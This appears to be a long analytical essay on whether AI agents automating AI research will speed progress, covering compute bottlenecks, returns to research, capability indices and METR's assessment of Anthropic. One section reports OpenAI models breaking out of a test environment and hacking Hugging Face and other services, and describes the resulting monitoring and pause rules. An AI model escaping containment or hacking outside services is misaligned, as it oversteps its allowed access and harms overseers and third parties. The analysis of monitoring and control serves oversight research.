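Fourfold a year is well within the range of these estimates, but the range is so wide that an acceleration would be hard to recognize. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is higher than the eightfold that Ball suggested automation might bring. If a lab announced an eightfold efficiency gain in a year, that could be a clear speed-up or a slight slowdown, depending on which estimate of the earlier pace was right. A lab could settle this for its own models using its records of how much compute each one used.

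### How much of the improvement depends on scale?

Some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The Transformer's design was the same in both cases, but anyone who tracked efficiency while training runs grew would have recorded rapid progress.

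When they extrapolated to 2023, following the trend in training compute among notable models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scales, contributed 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. All the scale-independent changes they included together gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

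This weakens the idea that 100,000 agents could make AI better just by finding more tweaks. If much of the past fourfold yearly gain came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, adding researchers without adding compute would not reproduce it. But the evidence is thin. As Epoch AI pointed out, the experiments were tiny, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, and it did not test improvements in data.

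Better data may have mattered more than better model designs, at least for small models. Patel and Han found that by 2025 data improvements alone had made training 12 times as efficient as in 2019, compared with 3.7 times for changes to the models. Together, they made training about 15 times as efficient, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. Patel and Han warned that careful data filtering might help large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too.

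Ryan Greenblatt saw a reason for optimism in their result. Many past improvements in data are ones that an automated researcher could find without a brilliant idea, by training models on different datasets and comparing them. Ball expected his 800 researchers to hand over this kind of work, and it is probably the best case for a large increase in efficiency gains. But the agents would still need compute for the training runs, and the gains from filtering the same web pages would eventually run out.

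### The prediction for 2026

Ball concluded that it would be wise to expect AI to progress faster in 2026 than in any previous year, and called this "probably the conservative forecast". He also wrote that automation would bring "at least a step-change improvement in AI progress", but did not say how to measure progress or how large a step he meant. A rise from 400 to 480 percent would hardly be a step change, so he must have expected either more from automation than his cautious cases allowed or considerable help from other sources.

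Ball did expect such help. Every frontier lab was about to open data centers far larger than any before, and he thought these alone might produce a jump in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also rises fourfold, effective compute, the amount a lab would have needed to get the same result with the old methods, rises 20-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the leading models in their data, whose training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold.

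Efficiency is only one of the two factors in effective compute, so speeding it up has a smaller effect on the total. In Ball's 800 percent case, effective compute would grow 40-fold a year instead of 20-fold, which is about 23 percent faster after accounting for compounding. Growth would be only 6 percent faster in the 480 percent case and 77 percent faster in the 4,000 percent case.

New data centers alone could have the same effect. If training compute grew tenfold in 2026 instead of fivefold and efficiency rose at its old rate, effective compute would also grow 40-fold. Progress that year could then be the fastest on record, as Ball predicted, even if automated research had added nothing.

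## What could keep a larger workforce from producing faster progress?

A lab that multiplied its research workforce by 100 without adding chips might make progress ten times as fast, or less than twice as fast, depending on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Two estimates based on frontier labs reach opposite conclusions about this. Agents would also duplicate one another's work, and good ideas would get harder to find. These limits make it doubtful that AI progress could keep accelerating on better software alone, but agents could still speed it up. The new data centers that Ball expected ease the shortage of chips, though perhaps less than he thought.

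### A hundred times the workers, the same chips

Testing 100 new training methods takes more chips than testing one, however many researchers a lab has. Tom Davidson made this case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He called it the best objection to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster without new hardware. According to the objection, adding more AI systems to write experiments stops helping past a certain point because the lab can't run them all.

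Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common version, with equal weights on labor and compute, is:

output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When σ is 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of their product.

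Suppose labor rises from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output rises to √100, or 10. If it is 0.5 (ρ = −1), output rises only to 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Even an infinite workforce would raise it only to 2, because compute would still limit the lab's experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the workforce | Output with an unlimited workforce |
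|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35× | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below 1, fixed compute caps progress. Growth from 5,000 workers to 100,000, as in Ball's forecast, would raise output 4.5-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 1.9-fold at 0.5. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI argument that used an estimate of about 0.7, from American manufacturing, to suggest that a software-only acceleration would soon fizzle out.

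These ceilings depend on where a lab starts. The table treats today's labor and compute as evenly matched, but a lab may already have too few people for its chips. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the online forum version of Davidson's note, imagined a world with today's compute and only one slow researcher. The commenter argued that the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers would barely outpace him. At an elasticity of 0.71, they would be less than six times as fast. A real lab with a few thousand ordinary people surely does better than that, so ceilings calculated this way can be far too low. They can also be too high if the lab is already short of chips.

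### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how labs respond to changes in the price of compute relative to wages. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

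Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. At that value, researchers could largely make up for scarce chips by designing and choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu then took into account that larger models may need larger experiments. If a lab's research compute grows tenfold but its largest models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. When they counted experiments at that scale instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

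The two results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Over the same years, wages fell as a share of labs' research spending. Spending more on compute as it gets cheaper suggests that labs can use it in place of labor, whereas spending more on experiments as they get more expensive suggests that labs can't do without them.

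The data are too weak to choose between the two. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every lab. They warned that the full-scale estimate could be "badly wrong" if this ratio had changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. The two sources may define research compute differently, and using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But there is little reason to assume that it held steady for a decade when figures for a single recent year range from a third of training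 compute to nine times as much.

### Could agents get by with fewer experiments?

Davidson thinks compute is less of a constraint than the manufacturing figure implies. Economists usually estimate such elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, but an AI workforce could change it by a factor of thousands. AI researchers can also test ideas on small versions of their models, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

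Better software also lets a lab do more with the chips it already has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* pointed out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a lab needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

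A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson saw no sign that it had. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence against 0.5, because research staff grew quickly over the same period and could have hidden part of the effect. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson conceded that one of the better arguments against a compute ceiling is weaker when the formula counts near-frontier experiments.

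He also argued that smarter researchers would get more from each experiment. He cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would improve if everyone at a lab were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. But Ball's forecast concerns the number of agents, and a hundred thousand intern-level agents might propose many experiments without choosing them any better.

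Davidson's most likely range is about 0.83 to 1. In that range, 100 times the workforce produces six to ten times the output, and the ceiling on output is at least 30 times the starting level. He bases this largely on his judgment that lower ceilings are implausible, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. The range seems reasonable for small experiments that a lab can scale up with confidence, but too high for methods that work only in very large models.

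### When agents repeat each other's work

Suppose a training run becomes unstable and 100 agents look for the cause. Thirty of them may suspect the same setting and test the same fix. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes" and represent it by raising research labor to a power below 1. If that power is 0.4, 100 times the labor produces about 6.3 times the output, 20 times the labor produces about 3.3 times, and 10 times the labor produces about 2.5 times.

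The loss from duplicated work comes on top of the shortage of chips. In the models that Whitfill and Wu and Tadepalli use, labor combines with other inputs to produce research effort, and the penalty for duplication is then applied to that effort. With an elasticity of 1, a workforce 100 times as large produces 10 times the effort, but an exponent of 0.4 reduces the gain to 2.5 times the pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace rises to only 1.3 times the original.

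Some research steps also have to happen in order. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) pointed out that the usual formula nonetheless sets no limit on how fast a lab can progress if it adds enough researchers.

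Agents might duplicate less work than people do. Researchers at rival companies repeat each other's experiments partly because they keep their results secret, whereas 100,000 agents in one lab could search a shared record of everything the lab had tried. A lab could also use its chips to run fewer agents faster. An agent that finishes a day's analysis in an hour lets the next experiment start sooner without putting more agents on the same problem. The exponent of 0.4 is therefore only an illustration, and it could be higher for a well-organized fleet of agents.

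### Does progress feed on itself or fade?

Research gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady improvement in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. In their example from AI, software that runs calculations on a chip and already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Such software might improve quickly for a few months and then hardly at all, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

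Models of an AI-driven acceleration use an equation from the economist Charles Jones. In simplified form:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β

Here λ is the exponent for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the lab run twice as many. The extra agents speed up the next doubling by a factor of 2^λ, while the harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

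Researchers usually express this as the return to research, r = λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. The table shows what happens when the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and β is 0.5.

| λ | Return to research | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 15.8 months | 22.4 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
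| 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 1 | 2 | 3 months | 16 days |

A return slightly above or below 1 makes little difference for the first few doublings. Even at 0.8, the lab's methods improve 32-fold in under six years. A return of 0.8 would be hard to tell from one of 1.2 over the two years covered by Ball's forecast.

Estimates of r fall both above and below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's central figures were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, while an earlier study of chess programs found 0.83, according to Tadepalli. Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research effort, although language models have borrowed important ideas from other fields, including computer vision. They thought the true returns might be higher, because research effort has probably grown more slowly in academia than in the labs.

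Correcting for fixed compute has a much larger effect. Ho and Whitfill estimated that about two thirds of research spending goes to compute and one third to people. At an elasticity of 1, increasing labor alone then brings only a third of the usual return. That reduces 1.89 to 0.63 and 1.26 to 0.42, so progress fades in both fields. So whether software can improve itself without more chips depends heavily on the first limit, experiments.

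Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold back the rest. The return from greater efficiency is only 1.07, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown almost as fast. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency condition failed.

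Tadepalli warned against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The simulations also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments, and including one would lower the share. Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. Progress fed on itself in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

Even a return well above 1 would not make progress instantaneous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly shrinks towards zero. If a lab needs three months to train and test each new model, it gets four generations a year, however capable its agents are. It could improve the software around a model in the meantime, but those gains would be easier to exhaust.

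### Is the loop five times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who also writes about technology, argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he thinks that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that labs need exponentially more resources just to keep up their current pace.

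Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

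The measured productivity gain was about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated it by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between two Claude models (1.09^16 is about 4). They considered the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Even so, 9 percent is three fifths of the gain required for the loop, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's.

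The gap widens if people's productivity affects only part of the research process. If labor contributes a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, a fourfold gain in each person's output multiplies total effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That is 2.9 percent per point, a fifth of the requirement. A twofold gain, which is closer to the estimate from Anthropic's code, provides about a tenth of the requirement. Under these assumptions, the loop is five to ten times too weak, as Naam says.

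But the loop may be getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average since February 2025, when coding agents were new, and a point gained at today's level could be worth more than a point gained then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. And METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same researchers, says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

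A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds things up. Suppose it has a fifth of the necessary strength. An improvement that people make then leads to a further improvement a fifth as large, which leads to another a fifth as large as that:

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

As long as the lab keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate, its algorithms eventually improve 25 percent faster than they would without the loop. The gain is 11 percent if the loop has a tenth of the necessary strength, and progress is 2.5 times as fast if it has three fifths.

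Naam's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion, but it doesn't count against Ball's forecast. An 11 to 25 percent speed-up falls between Ball's 480 percent case, which amounts to 1.1 times the earlier pace, and his 800 percent case, which amounts to 1.5 times. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay in his newsletter, was agnostic about an explosion. He doubted that the question mattered much in practice, because he expected AI to soon surpass people in most respects either way.

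### Why more data may not settle it

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought experts together to discuss how far labs could automate AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), reported no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau, even if labs kept using AI for more of their work. It also warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

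If a lab announced in 2027 that agents do 80 percent of its research tasks but its models are improving no faster than before, the bottleneck could be either the tasks humans still do or the experiments. If it is the human tasks, progress should accelerate suddenly once agents take them over, whereas if it is experiments, automating those tasks should change little. People could keep disagreeing about which it is until the lab automates the remaining tasks or gets many more chips for experiments.

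Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments that could separate the two views. For example, a lab could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the chips found half as many improvements, that would be strong evidence that careful thinking can replace compute. Labs could also test how reliably methods that work in small models carry over to large ones. Such experiments are much more informative than counting agents, but their results would be most convincing at the largest scale, where only a few companies can afford to run them. CSET's experts nonetheless saw value in better data, and CSET's report called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that justified preparing now.

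### Office politics and the physical world

Ball pointed to two limits that the formulas mostly leave out. One is how labs allocate compute. A researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to let her test it. Agents can help her refine it faster, but that sends more proposals to the same managers. If a lab can run ten large experiments a month and its researchers go from 20 proposals to 200, the managers have to reject 190 instead of 10. Having more proposals to choose from could still be valuable, but only if somebody can tell which ones are good.

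AI may also help labs decide which research to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Better judgment about the next step in a project would help managers compare proposals, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about what the company is for, such as whether to spend its chips on a better coding model or on robotics.

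Ball's other limit is data that labs have to gather in the physical world. An agent can write a program, run it and learn from the result thousands of times a day. A robot learning to fold laundry has to fold actual laundry, and researchers testing a drug have to wait for patients to respond. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues more generally that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

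This limit matters more for what AI can do outside the lab than for how fast AI research goes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that the wider economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to work. AI could therefore advance very quickly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while its progress in messier work continued at about the same pace. Agents could loosen the limit somewhat by building better simulations and practice tasks, but somebody would have to check them against reality.

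### When a lab stops its own training

Labs can also slow their research deliberately. According to Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting that work resume.

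OpenAI's two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones.

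The August restrictions on Astra followed early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Most of the chips they freed went to other models. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the chips in the training work it analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

Restricting one model therefore barely reduces a lab's total compute use, but it can still delay the most important research. Some of what researchers learn from other models will carry over to Astra, but methods that help only the most capable models have to wait. From July 20 to August 6, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning runs on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

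Restrictions of this kind are also likely to interrupt a larger workforce more often. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are supposed to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If one agent in 10,000 caused such an alarm each day, a lab with 2,000 agents would average one every five days, and a lab with 100,000 would average ten a day. Monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the compute agents use, so a lab with enough chips for 100,000 unmonitored agents could run about 83,000 monitored ones.

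OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would ease the burden on staff. But the lab would have to trust some agents to watch others, and a lab that had just discovered a break-in by its own agents might reasonably be slow to do that.

### Do the new data centers solve the problem?

Ball wrote in February that no model trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips had yet appeared, that the next generation, Rubin, would arrive within months, and that nobody knew what labs could do with gigawatts of computing power. He expected automated research to begin in earnest just as data centers of that size opened, which matters a great deal if chips are the main constraint on a large workforce.

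In the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, tripling a lab's compute without adding workers raises output 1.5-fold. Multiplying its workforce by 100 without adding compute raises it about twofold. Doing both raises it 5.8-fold, nearly twice the product of the two separate gains. New chips therefore raise output more at a lab with many agents, and vice versa. Ball treated the data centers as simply adding to the progress from automation, so he may have understated how much they could help.

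The AI industry as a whole has roughly tripled its computing capacity each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite worldwide growth of 3.3-fold a year, although Epoch AI's figure for the year to November 2026 was 2.6-fold. A single lab can grow faster than the industry, but running the agents would take up some of its new chips, and serving customers would take up more.

The new data centers help less if research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If a lab's chips triple while its biggest training run grows that much, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run falls by 25 to 40 percent. The lab could run more of them only if its largest models grew more slowly than its supply of chips. Competition makes that difficult, though a lab convinced that its agents had good ideas to test might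 do it.

Bigger data centers help with algorithmic improvements that are useful mainly at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only as long as the lab has enough training compute to use them. A hundred thousand agents might then find excellent methods that the lab can't use until its next data center opens.

Construction could also fall behind. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and developers have abandoned $85 billion worth of projects in three years.

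In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the increase accompanied greater use of its coding agent, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. The researchers may have run more experiments because agents made them easier to set up, or because more chips were available.

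## Did AI progress speed up in 2026?

Anthropic's models very probably improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years. METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, or 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. The best-known public index rose almost linearly for two years, until a record in November 2026 exceeded the trend. Ball was probably right that AI would progress faster in 2026 than in any earlier year. It is much less clear how much agents contributed, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to them.

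### How a capability index works

AI models outgrow individual tests quickly. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent on a benchmark, the results no longer show which model is better, and scores on a harder replacement mean something different. A capability index gets around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from one large table of results. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. In simplified form:

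expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The constant *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. For example, if *a* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 150, 73 percent on one of difficulty 140 and 95 percent on one of difficulty 120. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, as long as results from enough other models connect the tests they did take.

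With that value of *a*, every 10 extra points of ability multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.7, whatever its starting score. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute also multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor. Equal multiplications of effective compute should therefore add equal numbers of points. If a lab's effective compute grows 20-fold every year, its scores rise in a straight line. A straight line on the index already represents exponential growth in effective compute, and progress has sped up only if the line gets steeper.

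The method becomes less precise when benchmarks are too easy. Suppose a lab's best model improves from 170 to 175. On a benchmark of difficulty 170, its score would rise from 50 to 62 percent, which is easy to detect. On one of difficulty 130, it would rise from 98.2 to 98.9 percent, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. This is a problem for the newest models. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

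### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure a lab's acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

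Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR also knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

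METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15.

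The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was likely improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, according to Brinsa.

The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct answer. AP (2026) omitted that restriction when it reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly". A model's ability to solve programming problems can improve twice as fast as before without its ability to run a project doing the same, and METR regarded the link between the two as uncertain.

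When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration factor fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from later scores correcting that underestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. The first explanation favors a factor closer to 1.4, and the second gives more reason to trust 1.9.

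### A steeper line or a single jump?

A lab's scores can also rise quickly because of one unusually good model. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new family of models, Mythos, that was larger than Opus, previously its largest. If Mythos brought a one-time improvement, a line drawn through all the scores would be steeper than the underlying trend.

dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. As an illustration, suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 29 in one year. Progress could have been 1.9 times as fast all year, or there could have been a jump of 4.5 points and a steady gain of 24.5. The two accounts give the same total for 2026 but different expectations for 2027, when the second would add only 24.5 points unless there was another jump.

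METR's data are evidence against a jump with no acceleration, but they include too few models and have error bars too large to show how much of the gain was permanent. dprkay guessed that Anthropic had only recently reached about twice its old pace, and that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times. That seems at least as plausible as a sudden doubling in October 2025, since researchers need time to learn how to use a better model and more time to train its successor.

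### Training compute, bottlenecks and the share due to AI

A lab's scores on an index can rise faster simply because it spends more on training. If Anthropic's training compute had grown 25-fold in a year instead of fivefold, and its efficiency had still grown fourfold, its effective compute would have grown 100-fold instead of 20-fold. That alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast. METR had access to Anthropic's internal training figures and was confident that no such jump in training compute had happened. Training compute had presumably kept growing, but not fast enough to explain faster progress.

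METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

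*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This bears directly on whether a shortage of chips for experiments will hold back a larger workforce, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a lab that can keep buying chips could go a year without reaching a limit that would have stopped it immediately on a fixed supply. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell whether METR thought experiments needed few extra chips or expected Anthropic to obtain plenty.

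### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

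Anthropic's stated reason is believable, because an estimate of how much each new method had helped would be valuable to a competitor. But readers would need the same estimate to check whether progress came from better algorithms, and whether agents had found them. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all the evidence might therefore still disagree with the 80 percent figure.

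METR disclosed two other complications. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. The main estimate would be easier to trust if a second team could repeat the analysis, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

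### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa described a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because most readers would expect "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something like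 1.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed their early warning threshold. METR had criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, and by November METR was estimating such an acceleration.

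For the August factor, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with its earlier pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. Progress would then be 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is still "not yet by a factor of 2". The factor would be higher if research without AI would have slowed down, for example because the easier ideas were running out.

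Whether the speedup is just under or just over twofold matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The central estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can't show whether she is right, but the interval extends far enough above two to make her view reasonable.

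### What the other indices show

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses public models from every developer. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. nostalgebraist pointed out in a LessWrong shortform thread that the 2024 speedup came with the first reasoning models and that the trend had been roughly constant since. The index rose as fast in early 2026 as in 2025, so it doesn't support the idea that progress had sped up across the industry.

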